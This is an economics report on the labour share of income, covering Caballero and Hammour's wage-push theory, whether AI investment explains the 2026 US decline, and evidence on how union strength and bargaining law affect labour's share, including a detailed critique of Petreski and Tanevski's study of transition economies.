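The simulated rise in unemployment is weak evidence for the theory, because Caballero and Hammour chose the size of the changes in labour law to produce a final rate of around 12%. The fall in the labour share depends on their choice of 6 for σ, near the top of their estimates, though they did not set the fall directly. They acknowledge that the simulation also produces a rise in investment that did not occur in France.

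Similar movements occurred elsewhere in continental Europe. Blanchard (1997) found that the labour share there rose from 66% in 1970 to 69% in 1981, then fell to 59% in 1995. It stayed roughly stable in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Blanchard's explanation also starts with a rise in the wages that workers required in the 1970s, but he later argued that this and the cost of capital could not account for all of the unemployment, and that something must also have reduced firms' demand for labour.

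Caballero and Hammour accept that oil shocks and high interest rates, which hit the same economies in these years, both contributed to unemployment. But they point out that expensive credit should have discouraged firms from using more capital per unit of output, and French firms used more. This is a good argument against interest rates as the main cause of the shift from labour to capital. It doesn't rule out new labour-saving technology that firms would have adopted without any wage push.

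The French case is also an imperfect guide to collective bargaining. The simulation keeps workers' share of the rent at one half and changes the cost of dismissals, unemployment benefits, payroll contributions and the amount of investment that a firm loses if it parts with its workers. The changes strengthen labour's position, but a union contract would not normally set most of these things. Investors might respond in the same way to a union that won a larger share of the rent, but the simulation doesn't test that.

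Economists have used the theory to interpret other surprising results. In their 1999 paper, Bentolila and Saint-Paul found that more labour conflicts over the preceding five years were associated with a lower labour share, and suggested a delayed response to wage pushes as one explanation. Petreski and Tanevski also suggest a delay in transition economies, but in their account the gain comes after a loss. That would need a different mechanism from Caballero and Hammour's, in which the gain comes first. Petreski and Tanevski also partly blame looser labour law for the loss, whereas in France stricter protection set off the substitution.

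The labour share can lose its initial gain even before firms install new equipment. González (2025), in *Bargaining Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, estimates that increases in American workers' bargaining power raised the labour share at first but then had negligible or negative effects on it. This is probably because the increases reduced output and left more people looking for work, which moderated wage demands.

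With AI, the early gain might not last as long as it did in France. A steelmaker has to wait for its plant to wear out, but a film studio can change its methods with each production and subscribe to software without building anything. The current Hollywood contracts last four years, which may be long enough for studios to adapt. A clause that restricts AI affects this adaptation by limiting the methods an employer can choose when it next invests.

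Caballero and Hammour's simulation in which firms keep their old methods gives an idea of what the strictest possible clause could do. The labour share ends at 71.2%, compared with 63.9% when firms change their methods, but unemployment is just as high and output is lower. Workers' total pay, which is the labour share multiplied by output, ends about 8% below its starting level if firms keep their old methods and 11% below if they change them.

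## Is AI lowering the labour share?

The US labour share fell again in the third quarter of 2026, from a record low of 52.8% in the second, while companies were investing heavily in AI. But the share has lost 11 points since about 2001, roughly 8 of them by 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. AI could explain only part of the decline since 2017, and several other explanations also fit the figures.

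### Where the share stands

The labour share in US nonfarm business, which makes up about three quarters of the economy, was 52.8% according to the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reported that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve put its normal range after the Second World War at 60% to 65%.

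The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) reports the labour share for the third quarter as an index rather than a percentage. The index fell by 0.7%, which would lower a share of 52.8% to about 52.4%. The true level could be nearer 53%, because the bureau keeps revising earlier quarters. For example, it lowered its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 54.1% to 53.7%.

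A later revision instead reduced the estimated fall in the labour share. The September release showed labour costs per unit of output rising by 1.4% over the year to the second quarter, while the price of value added rose by 4.7%. The labour share is the ratio of the two, so on those figures it fell by about 3%. By November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the fall over the same year at 1.8%, about two fifths smaller.

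The table uses the index to estimate when the share fell, assuming that the second-quarter level is still 52.8%.

| Period | Fall in the labour share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Early 2000 to 2017 | about 8 |
| 2017 to third quarter of 2025 | about 2.7 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | about 0.9 |

Employees' pay is also low as a share of gross domestic income. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This measure covers the whole economy but leaves out the labour income of the self-employed, so it is lower than the bureau's. Employees' share is on course to stay below half for all of 2026, the first full year it would have done so since records began in 1929, while profits have reached a record share.

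### The case for AI

Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are near-perfect substitutes for workers in certain occupations. Their price is also falling fast. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, as it is for near-perfect substitutes, cheaper capital takes a larger share of income. Prakken therefore calls a falling labour share the surefire marker that firms have adopted agents.

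The price of AI has fallen sharply. Yango cites estimates by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. If spending rose 2.4-fold and output 21-fold, spending per unit of output fell by almost 90% a year. Total spending still grew, as Prakken's argument implies it would. But many firms were using AI for the first time, and some AI replaced older software or did new work, so these figures don't show how easily AI replaces workers.

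National productivity statistics offer some support. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics analysis that uses software investment as a proxy for AI adoption. This investment grew by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. Indeed concludes that AI has so far raised output per hour through capital spending, not greater efficiency.

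That is the pattern we would expect if firms were replacing labour with capital. But software is a crude proxy for AI because it includes accounting systems and much else that has little to do with AI. In a later commentary, Indeed Hiring Lab listed early effects of AI as only one possible reason output was growing faster than hours. Firms might also have become more efficient in other ways or made better use of their existing staff.

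The third-quarter figures fit the AI explanation better than the second-quarter figures do. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% and labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), so hourly pay must have risen by about 2.9%, less than productivity. One quarter is weak evidence, especially because these figures are preliminary.

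US output is about $33 trillion a year, and one percentage point of the labour share in nonfarm business is worth about $250 billion. Total pay would have had to be about $220 billion, or 1.6%, higher to prevent the past year's fall in the labour share. If AI caused the whole fall, it must have held pay down by that much relative to output.

### Prices, profits and large firms

Labour's share had its largest quarterly drop of the past year in the second quarter of 2026. Output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 1.4% that quarter, compared with an average of 2.1% since late 2019. Hourly pay rose at a rate of 2.6%, while the price of business value added rose at a rate of 7.4%, according to the September release. The share fell mainly because prices rose much faster than pay. If firms had been replacing large numbers of workers with AI, output per hour should have risen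 faster.

At the same time, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8% over the year to the second quarter, while their labour costs per unit rose by only 0.4%. This pattern could come from greater market power, a surge in demand, or a jump in the price of something that takes few workers to produce, such as oil. The figures can't separate these causes, but none of them requires machines to replace workers.

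The labour share can also fall because output moves to firms that were already very profitable. Suppose two firms each have value added of 100, and one pays its workers 70 while the other pays 40. Their combined labour share is 55%. If the second firm grows to 150 and the first shrinks to 50, while each keeps the same labour share, total pay is 95 out of 200 and the combined share is 47.5%.

AI could lower the labour share without replacing any workers. If businesses buy more chips and computing from suppliers with small payrolls and large profits, the national labour share falls even if the buyers keep all their staff. An agreement between a union and one of the buyers would not prevent this part of the fall. The same thing would happen if the growing firms sold something unrelated to AI, so rising profits at a few large companies don't by themselves show that AI is the cause.

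### Trade, unions and measurement

Older explanations fit the long decline in labour's share better than they fit the past year. The news site GDN Online lists weaker unions, the move of relatively well-paid manufacturing jobs to cheaper countries, and automation. Trade and union decline were already under way when the share began to fall, before AI agents were in use. But we can't tell from a list of plausible causes how many percentage points each contributed.

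Popular Information also points to the growth of gig work. It cites an estimate that a typical construction worker can lose up to $19,526 a year in income and benefits by working as an independent contractor instead of an employee. The labour share may not reflect this loss, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees and so counts pay that the contractor no longer receives. Gig work is therefore more likely to lower employees' share of gross domestic income than to lower the bureau's measure.

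Tariffs can also lower the measured labour share without changing how workers and owners divide income. The bureau divides pay by the value of output including taxes on production and imports, although neither group receives that money. Suppose a firm has value added of 100, pays its workers 60 and then raises its prices to cover a new tariff of 4. Measured output rises to 104 and the labour share falls from 60% to 57.7%, although workers still receive 60 and owners 40.

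Prakken removes these taxes from the calculation because customs duties have surged. In the adjusted series, the labour share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, then did not decline between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. This is good evidence against the claim that AI had caused a large fall in the national labour share by early 2026. AI could still have had a smaller effect, or one confined to certain industries, that other changes offset.

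The adjusted series also ends just before the labour share fell for two more quarters. Tariffs alone are unlikely to explain the second-quarter fall, because profits per unit of output also rose sharply, and the adjusted measure still includes profits. An updated series could therefore show a decline, but it would not show whether AI or higher profit margins had caused it.

### What studies of AI have measured

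The effect of AI is easier to separate from the effects of tariffs and oil prices in studies of individual workers and firms than in national accounts. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments, job advertisements and employment records. Generative AI raised productivity by about 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and 15% to 30% in field experiments.

These gains don't show that the labour share has fallen, because competition may pass them on to customers. An experiment that times people as they write or code doesn't measure later changes in prices or pay. More than 70% of the experiments also used simple, well-defined tasks, so they provide little evidence about whole jobs.

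Evidence on employment comes closer to showing whether AI is lowering the labour share. In the United States, companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%. On online freelance markets, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, although demand for work on AI itself rose. In Denmark, the economic effects were smaller than 1%.

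Even the American result would explain only a modest part of the national decline. If workers aged 22 to 25 receive 5% of all pay, and their total pay fell by 13% at every American employer, national payroll would fall by 0.65%. That would lower the labour share by about a third of a percentage point if output stayed the same. The actual effect by 2025 was probably smaller, because many employers had not adopted AI and hiring cuts take time to shrink a workforce. The effect would be larger if AI also held down the pay of older workers, who receive most of the country's pay.

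The evidence from earlier technologies is mixed. In *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on Wages and Labour Income Shares*, Ghodsi, Stehrer and Barišić (2024) compared 38 industries in 32 countries between 1996 and 2017. Industries with more patents tended to have higher wages but slightly lower labour shares, which they take as a sign that firms pass on only part of the profit from new technology to workers. Industries with more robots tended to have higher labour shares, and spending on computers and communications equipment had no significant effect.

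These are correlations, and firms may install robots where labour is already expensive. None of the three measures isolates AI, and the data end before generative AI existed.

### How a larger stock of AI could affect pay

Yango's model, in which better AI can lower the labour share while raising wages, treats AI as a separate type of capital. A simpler calculation with the same basic structure and illustrative figures gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that workers receive 58% of income, the owners of AI 2% and the owners of other capital 40%. The stock of AI then grows tenfold, while employment and the amount of other capital stay the same. Other capital still receives 40% of income, so any increase in AI's share comes from labour's share.

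| Elasticity between labour and AI | Labour share afterwards | Change in output | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58.9% | +3.6% | +5.1% |
| 1.5 | 55.9% | +7.0% | +3.1% |
| 3 | 51.7% | +10.9% | −1.1% |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the labour share falls by about 2 points but wages rise by 3%. Wages fall only if the elasticity is above 2.5. If investors then added other capital until it earned its original return, wages would end up higher in all three cases, but the labour shares would stay as they are in the table.

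Prakken and Yango therefore differ mainly over how many jobs AI can take over entirely. Prakken's near-perfect substitutes exist in particular occupations, while Yango's elasticity is an average for the economy. That average could rise as agents learn to do more kinds of work, and an estimate based on older forms of automation would not reflect that increase.

Yango also assumes that firms keep a constant margin between prices and costs, as the simpler calculation implicitly does. If AI lets a few firms widen their margins, the labour share could fall further and wages could rise less than the table shows.

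## Does stronger bargaining raise the labour share in rich countries?

Stronger bargaining usually goes with a higher labour share in rich countries, but few studies show that one causes the other. The best evidence of a causal effect comes from the growth of American unions in the 1930s and 1940s. Economists disagree about how much those unions' later decline contributed to the fall in the US labour share. German law used to require more firms to give workers seats on their boards, and having such seats seems to have no effect on the labour share.

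### When American unions grew

The main US government household survey did not ask about union membership until 1973, when unions were already in decline. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, filled the gap with opinion polls, mostly Gallup's, that asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. The polls contain about 980,000 responses from 1936 to 1986.

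Over the long run, the labour share was 4.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher when union density was ten points higher. Farber and colleagues regard this as an upper bound. The estimate includes any effect unions had through politics and social norms, and another factor might have changed both union density and the labour share.

To isolate the effect of union density, Farber and colleagues used two national policies that helped unions more in some states than in others. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave workers a legal route to union recognition. During the Second World War, the National War Labor Board promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. The researchers measured each state's exposure to the first policy by the number of members that unions gained through official elections and large recognition strikes, and to the second by the value of the state's defence contracts per head. Using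 only the growth in density that these two measures predicted, they estimated that ten more points of density raised a state's labour share by 3.3 points.

War production might have raised the labour share even without unions, for example by increasing demand for less skilled workers. The Korean War provides a test, because largely the same states won defence contracts but the government no longer attached pro-union conditions to them. Korean War spending had no visible effect on union density or inequality. This makes it more likely that unions, rather than munitions orders, were responsible for the change in the 1940s. Farber and colleagues also found no sign that unions made states poorer, which could have happened if employers had stopped investing.

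The estimate is still fragile. It depends on two episodes, and the estimate from the Wagner Act alone is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Excluding Michigan, the state most exposed to both policies, makes the effect smaller, though still statistically significant. Unions in those years also organised the largest companies in the country, including General Motors, Ford and U.S. Steel. Farber and colleagues advise extreme caution in applying the result to other periods.

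### When American unions declined

Private sector union membership in the United States has fallen from over a third of workers in the 1950s to about 6%. In *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* (2020), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argue that this decline is the clearest sign of a loss of worker power, and that this loss can explain the whole fall in the labour share since the early 1980s.

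Stansbury and Summers began by estimating labour rents, the part of pay that workers receive only because their employer shares its profits with them. Union members earn more than similar non-members, and employees of large firms and of certain industries, such as mining and utilities, earn more than similar people elsewhere. They counted the whole union premium as rent but only half of the other two premiums, since some of the difference may reflect skills that surveys miss or compensation for unpleasant work. The table shows the results for nonfinancial corporations as a percentage of value added after depreciation. The rows don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

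| Source of rent | 1982 | 1996 | 2006 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union membership | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Large firms | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| High-paying industries | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 11.7 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

Labour rents fell by 5.8 points, while the labour share of these corporations fell by 4.4 points. The union premium accounts for 2.1 points, a little under half of the fall in the share. Its true contribution could be larger, because non-union employers may once have paid more to keep unions out. If the wartime estimate of Farber and colleagues applied equally to falling union density, the 12-point decline between 1968 and 2014 would have lowered the labour share by about 4 points.

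The timing fits less well, because union rents had already lost 1.3 of their 2.1 points by 1996, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labour share, which covers a wider group of businesses, fell mostly after 2000.

Rents can also disappear without passing to anyone else. If foreign competition forces a carmaker to cut its prices, its workers may lose their premium and its owners their profits. But Stansbury and Summers found that 73% of the decline in labour rents was in industries where returns to capital rose, so in those industries, at least, the lost rents seem to have gone to owners.

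A rise in firms' market power could produce the same figures. Farhi and Gourio had earlier explained falling labour shares and high profits by a rise in the average markup, the margin of price over cost, from 8% to 15%. Stansbury and Summers fitted the same model with the markup fixed at 15%, and found that workers' share of pure profits had to fall from 44% to 2%. Both versions fit the main data on profits, investment and income shares, so these data can't show which is right. Stansbury and Summers prefer their own explanation partly because a loss of worker power would also help explain why unemployment fell without setting off inflation, while a rise in monopoly power would not.

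They also compared industries. Between 1997 and 2012, the average industry's labour share fell by 5.2 points. Lower labour rents were associated with 4.3 points of this fall, and greater concentration of sales among large firms with only 0.5. However, rents had fallen by only 1.6 points. If rents passed from workers to owners, each point should have reduced the labour share by one point, not by 2.7. Either the method misses much of the rent, or something else, such as automation, also lowered the labour share in the same industries. Over the longer period from 1987 to 2016, the comparison implies a fall of 10.1 points, almost twice the actual one. The comparison between states is more believable because each point of lost union rent was associated with a fall of about one point in the labour share, after allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends.

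State right-to-work laws, which bar unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees, offer another test. Stansbury and Summers cite Hazell (2019), who found that these laws reduce a state's labour share. But when Farber and colleagues tried to use the laws in an earlier version of their study, they found no robust effect on union density. The laws might have weakened unions financially without driving many members away. If they didn't, it is hard to see how they could have changed the labour share through bargaining.

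In a comment in the same Brookings volume, Steven Davis accepts that the average worker's premium fell but doubts that total labour rents fell as much. The survey behind the estimates records the highest salaries poorly, and the top 1% of earners received about 15% of all wages in 2016, roughly double their share in 1980. If rents moved from machine operators to executives and bankers, the average premium would fall while the labour share stayed the same.

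Trade is the main rival to union decline as an explanation for the fall in labour's share of income. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) found the evidence for union decline inconclusive. They suggested that the share may have fallen because firms moved the most labour-intensive stages of production abroad, a possibility they left for others to investigate. According to MR Online, greater exposure to imports accounted for about 85% of the fall in employees' share of income between 1987 and 2011, but this is also a correlation.

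Stansbury and Summers looked at 18 manufacturing industries and found that labour rents fell most where imports from low-wage countries had grown least. These imports therefore probably did not destroy the rents, but trade could still have lowered the labour share. Suppose a shoe company moves its stitching abroad and keeps design and marketing at home. If the work it keeps has a lower labour share than stitching, the company's labour share falls even if the remaining staff keep their full wage premium. Trade can also weaken bargaining before any imports arrive, because an employer that could move production has less to lose if talks fail.

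### Evidence from other rich countries

In *The decline in the wage share*, Guschanski and Onaran (2020) compared bargaining power and technology as explanations for the decline, using industry data from 14 OECD countries from 1970 to 2014, and attributed it to weaker bargaining power. In slides on a 2017 version from the Greenwich Political Economy Research Centre, they report that higher union density in an industry went with a higher labour share, even excluding the pay of the top 1%. The effect came mainly from low-skilled workers in manufacturing. High-skilled workers' share of income was lower where density was higher, so some of union members' gains seem to have come from better-paid colleagues rather than from owners.

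Comparisons of this kind can control for many differences between industries, but union membership still depends on conditions within each industry. Changes in employment law come closer to an experiment. Ciminelli, Duval and Furceri (2022), in *Employment Protection Deregulation and Labor Shares in Advanced Economies*, studied major reforms that made dismissals easier in 26 countries between 1970 and 2013. Dismissal laws aren't part of collective bargaining, but workers who are expensive to dismiss can hold out for better pay.

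Other events in the year of a reform could also change a country's labour share, so Ciminelli and colleagues compared industries that the reform should affect more with those it should affect less. Dismissal rules matter more where firms regularly adjust their workforce. Deregulation should also reduce the labour share more where firms can't easily replace machines with workers, because those firms hire few extra people when labour becomes cheaper. The labour share did fall more in the industries expected to be most affected. Ciminelli and colleagues attribute about a tenth of the labour share's decline in advanced economies to deregulation. That estimate is less well supported than the difference between industries, because comparing industries can't directly measure an effect they all shared.

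Their result appears to conflict with Caballero and Hammour's account of France, where the labour share rose at first after dismissal rules became stricter but eventually fell. Both could be right if deregulation works the same way in reverse, because the share would then fall soon after a reform and might recover later.

Other findings also suggest that stronger bargaining can lower the labour share. Pak, Pionnier and Schwellnus find in *Labour Share Developments in OECD Countries Over the Past Two Decades* that higher minimum wages, which strengthen workers' position, can reduce it. The right-to-manage model predicts this when firms can easily replace labour. The lower labour share that Bentolila and Saint-Paul found after years of labour conflict may be another example, but strikes are not a clear sign of strength. A powerful union may win a rise just by threatening to strike, while a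 weaker one may have to strike against a pay cut. If workers also strike because their share is already falling, the same correlation would appear even if the strikes helped them.

### Seats on the board

Some workers have a formal say in how their company is run, separate from their right to negotiate pay. German law reserved a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which oversees a company's managers, for workers at certain firms. A reform abolished this rule for firms incorporated after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared firms incorporated before and after the change. Because older firms might differ from younger ones for other reasons, they also compared this difference with the one between older and younger limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

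Jäger and colleagues found that board seats for workers had no effect on wages, on how far firms shared their profits with workers, or on the labour share. Industry-wide agreements set much of the pay in Germany, but this probably does not explain the result, because the seats had no effect on wages even in firms with particularly flexible pay. The simplest explanation is that shareholders' representatives held the other two thirds of the seats and could outvote the workers.

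Firms with workers on the board had long-term capital stocks 40% to 50% larger than those of firms without them, a more surprising effect given the risk of hold-up. Workers may support investment that secures their jobs, or the board may let both sides make promises they can keep.

A working-paper version of the study, also called *Labor in the Boardroom*, reports that capital's share of income increased, which would leave less for labour, and that firms with worker directors outsourced less. Doing more work in-house can raise a firm's measured labour share without any change in pay. The published version may therefore have found no effect because these changes offset each other.

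The German experiment is most relevant to agreements like Kaiser Permanente's, which give workers a voice in decisions about AI but no claim on the savings. It suggests that such a voice needn't discourage investment, but won't raise the labour share unless workers can use it to win something else. The comparison is limited because a board votes on a company's whole strategy, while Kaiser's task force makes recommendations about technology.

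### Why the estimates differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure bargaining power differently. Those that use union density may miss much of workers' power in countries where agreements cover many non-members. Coverage overstates that power if a union with few members negotiates for a whole industry and gives little weight to jobs lost outside its membership. Guschanski and Onaran's slides cite two 2015 studies suggesting that coverage well above density can reduce the labour share for this reason.

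The effects of unions may also extend far beyond their members. Farber and colleagues estimated the effect of union density on income inequality in the country as a whole, and found only about a sixth of that effect when they counted just the incomes of union households. They suspect that the smaller estimate is too low, but part of the gap probably reflects employers who matched union pay and governments that responded to union pressure. A study that compares members with non-members would miss both effects.

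The period matters because employers had fewer alternatives to union labour in the 1940s than they do now. Even in 1989, imports from low-wage countries made up more than 1% of the US market in only three manufacturing industries. A car plant in 1940s Michigan had few ways to escape a union contract. This may help explain why the wartime gains lasted, while González found only temporary gains over a period that includes later decades.

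Reverse causation and confounding could bias the results in either direction. Unions have more to gain at profitable firms, where the labour share is often low, and workers may organise because they feel they are losing ground. Both would hide a positive effect of bargaining on the labour share. A booming local economy could strengthen unions and raise pay at the same time, which would exaggerate the effect.

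Newer studies deal with this problem better but focus on pay. *How Much Do Workers Benefit from Labor Unions*, which David Wasser co-wrote, compares workplaces where unions won recognition elections with those where they lost. It follows more than two million workers from four years before the vote to ten years after. The American Economic Association's *Unionization and wage inequality* (June 2026) describes a study that uses administrative salary records to separate the effect of unions at Canadian universities from differences between the universities that unionised and those that did not. Without a measure of value added, neither design can establish what happened to the labour share, and that measure means little for universities.

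Falling union density may itself be a result of technology and trade. Production workers in manufacturing, who were heavily unionised, fell from 16.3% of American employees outside farming in 1977 to 6% in 2016. Davis calculates that this shift alone accounts for 17% to 25% of the fall in private sector union membership. He adds that foreign competition left workers less profit to bargain over, and so less reason to join a union. Stansbury and Summers reply that membership fell at similar rates in industries that face foreign competition and in those that don't, and fell much further in the United States than in many other countries with the same technology. This makes it unlikely that technology and trade explain most of the decline, but some of the simple correlation between union density and the labour share would still reflect their effects rather than those of unions.

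AI could create the same confusion. Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff, 300 of them in a union, and AI eliminates 100 of the union members' jobs. Union density falls from 30% to 22%, and the labour share probably falls too. An economist who saw only these two declines might blame the lower labour share on a weaker union, even if the union bargained just as effectively for its 200 remaining members.

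## What did the study of transition economies find?

Petreski and Tanevski based their finding about transition economies on a comparison of manufacturing industries in 69 countries around 2020. Because the comparison covers a single point in time, it can't show whether unions reduced the labour share in those economies or will raise it later.

The study appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in the journal *Empirical Economics* in November 2024. The two abstracts give the same sample and largely the same conclusions. In the working paper's abstract, Petreski and Tanevski wrote that higher bargaining power "results in" a lower labour share in transition economies. In the journal, they softened this to "is associated with", which fits the evidence better, and added the structural transformation of these economies to their explanation.

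### How the study measured bargaining power

The industry data come from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and cover 23 branches of manufacturing. Many countries report wages but not the value added that Petreski and Tanevski needed to calculate a labour share. For 2000 to 2021, the database has 41,360 annual wage figures for individual industries but only 9,829 for value added.

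The first set of bargaining measures, from the ILO, consists of union density, bargaining coverage and four measures of industrial disputes: the number of strikes and lockouts, the days of work lost to them, the number of workers involved, and the number involved in manufacturing alone. These series have too many gaps to follow countries over time, so the study uses each country's latest figure, usually from 2020 and never from before 2015.

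The final sample has 69 countries, 28 of them transition economies. With 23 branches in each country, there could be 1,587 observations. The regression for union density uses 236 of them, and the one for bargaining coverage uses 176. Eight countries with complete data could supply 176 observations, so the results may depend on far fewer than 69 countries.

The second set of measures describes labour law. Petreski and Tanevski read the ILO's summaries of the law in 70 countries, scored each provision by how favourable it was to collective bargaining, and averaged the scores into five indices on a common scale with a maximum of 6. The indices cover:

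- the basic requirements for bargaining, such as whether the law demands good faith;
- the characteristics of agreements, including how long they last and how the parties can amend or end them;
- the extension of agreements to firms that didn't sign them, and exemptions from this;
- the legal standing of the councils in which governments, employers and unions meet;
- the number of members on these councils and whether other groups take part.

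This is a sensible way to compare countries where membership figures aren't very informative, but some of the scoring is questionable. An extended agreement gets the lowest score for its exemption rules if employers can't win an exemption, although such an agreement probably protects workers best. A national council gains a point for roughly every 60 extra members, but its size has no obvious connection with workers' ability to win higher pay.

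Missing information is a bigger problem, because the study scores it as zero, below even the least favourable law. The average score for exemptions is only 0.44. Since an actual law scores at least 1, the study must have had no information on exemptions for at least 56% of the countries. The reported averages of all five indices match the scores for individual provisions only if the zeros are included. A country can therefore appear hostile to bargaining because its entry in the database is incomplete.

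### The result for all countries

The study's main equation is

ln s = constant + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln TFP + β₃ Δln n + γ ln b

where s is the labour share, k is the capital-output ratio, TFP is total factor productivity, Δln n is the growth in employment and b is a measure of bargaining power. The coefficient γ gives the percentage difference in the labour share that goes with a 1% difference in bargaining power. The legal indices enter the equation without logarithms, so their coefficients refer to a one-point difference in the index.

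Petreski and Tanevski first estimated the equation with fixed effects, which remove constant differences between groups of observations. The groups can't be countries, because each country has only one value for measures such as union density, and removing all differences between countries would also remove the differences in density. Every estimate of γ therefore compares one country with another. If countries with strong unions also tend to be richer or have less informal work, the estimate may partly reflect those differences.

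The study used instrumental variables to deal with this problem. An instrument is a variable that predicts bargaining power but has no other connection with the labour share. The two instruments are the previous figure for union density, usually from a year earlier, and the number of years since a country ratified the ILO's convention on collective bargaining.

The earlier density figure is a doubtful instrument because it has almost the same causes as the current one. If a country's history shaped both its unions and its wages, last year's density reflects that history as much as this year's does. Most of the regressions pass the study's standard test of the instruments, but that test checks only whether the instruments give consistent answers, which they could do even if both were flawed.

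| Bargaining measure | γ with fixed effects | γ with instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Union density | 0.086 | −0.372 (not significant) |
| Bargaining coverage | 0.083 | 0.141 |
| Number of strikes and lockouts | 0.052 | 0.131 |
| Days lost | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.145 |
| Workers involved, all industries | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| Workers involved, manufacturing | 0.098 | 0.122 |

Petreski and Tanevski conclude from their instrumental-variable estimates that 10% more bargaining power is associated with a labour share about 1.2% to 1.5% higher. That would raise a share of 40% by about half a percentage point. Four of the six measures of bargaining power fit this range. The estimate for workers involved in disputes in all industries is only 0.7%, and the estimate for union density is negative but too imprecise to interpret.

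With fixed effects, a rise in union density from the sample average of 23% to 33% is associated with a labour share about 3% higher, or 1.3 percentage points if the share starts at 40%. This is well below the 3.3 points that Farber and colleagues found for American states. Both estimates are positive, but the settings are too different to use one to confirm the size of the other.

The dispute measures are harder to interpret. They are totals, not rates per worker, so a large country can have more strikes than a small one even if its workers are no more likely to strike. They also include lockouts, in which the employer stops the work.

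Some of the results for labour law are too large to believe. When the study uses instrumental variables, a one-point rise in the index for the characteristics of agreements is associated with a 44% higher labour share. Countries typically differ from the average on this index by about 1.4 points, which would raise a labour share of 40% to 66%. With fixed effects, the same difference would raise it to only 43%. The instruments may have made the bias worse instead of removing it.

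### The reversal in transition economies

For three of the six ILO measures, Petreski and Tanevski added an interaction term, which lets γ take a different value in transition economies. The estimate for those economies is the coefficient for other countries plus the interaction coefficient.

| Measure and method | Other countries | Interaction | Transition economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, fixed effects | 0.137 | −0.595 | −0.458 |
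| Density, instruments | −0.980 (not significant) | 2.057 (not significant) | 1.077 |
| Coverage, fixed effects | 0.096 | −0.187 | −0.091 |
| Coverage, instruments | 0.252 | −0.684 | −0.432 |
| Strikes and lockouts, fixed effects | 0.052 | 0.009 (not significant) | 0.061 |
| Strikes and lockouts, instruments | 0.135 | 0.054 (not significant) | 0.189 |

Three of the six interactions are significant, all negative. In the fixed-effects estimates, a transition economy with 10% higher coverage has a labour share about 0.9% lower, and one with 10% higher density has a share about 4.3% lower.

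A significant interaction shows that transition economies differ from other countries, but not that bargaining goes with a lower labour share there, because the true total could still be zero. The working paper gives no margin of error for the totals, but treating the two groups of countries as separate samples allows a rough estimate. The −0.09 for coverage then has a standard error of about 0.065, so the true figure could easily be zero. The −0.46 for density has a standard error of about 0.19 and is more clearly negative, as is the coverage estimate that uses instruments. Petreski and Tanevski acknowledge in their discussion that bargaining may not have mattered in transition economies, but they leave this out of their abstract.

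Even these margins may be too narrow. Twenty industries in one country all have the same union density, so they provide much less information about the effect of density than twenty countries would. Standard errors that treat the industries as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

The density estimate is also too large to be a plausible effect of unions. Petreski and Tanevski put union density at 6% in Estonia and 36.9% in Albania. Their coefficient implies that an Albanian industry would have less than half the labour share of an Estonian one with the same capital-output ratio, productivity and employment growth. It also implies that the fall in Armenia's union density from 38.4% to 20.6% over a decade would have raised its labour share by a third. The estimate probably reflects other differences between countries, such as how far each had reformed its economy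 or how many people worked informally.

The strike results show no reversal, but they are weak evidence against one. The working paper's table reports the general difference between transition economies and other countries for the density and coverage regressions, but not for the strike regressions. That estimate would be missing if only one transition economy had usable strike data.

The results for bargaining laws are similar to those for density and coverage, at least with fixed effects. All five interactions are negative, although one is only marginally significant. With instruments, only the interactions for the characteristics of agreements and the extension of agreements remain significant, the former again marginally. Two of the other three become positive but are too imprecise to support any conclusion. The more robust result, for extension, comes from the index that includes the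 score for exemptions, for which more than half of the countries had no information.

### Do delay and automation explain the result?

Petreski and Tanevski suggest that governments loosened labour law to attract foreign companies and create jobs. The multinationals that arrived automated production and made markets more concentrated, without confronting unions directly. Workers therefore gained bargaining rights but not a larger share of income, though that may come later.

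The study does not observe any such delay. Detecting one would require following the same countries from the time workers gained bargaining power until the labour share responded. A comparison of countries in 2020 would look the same whether the gain was still to come, had already faded, or would never happen. Caballero and Hammour's theory, which the study cites for the delay, predicts an early gain.

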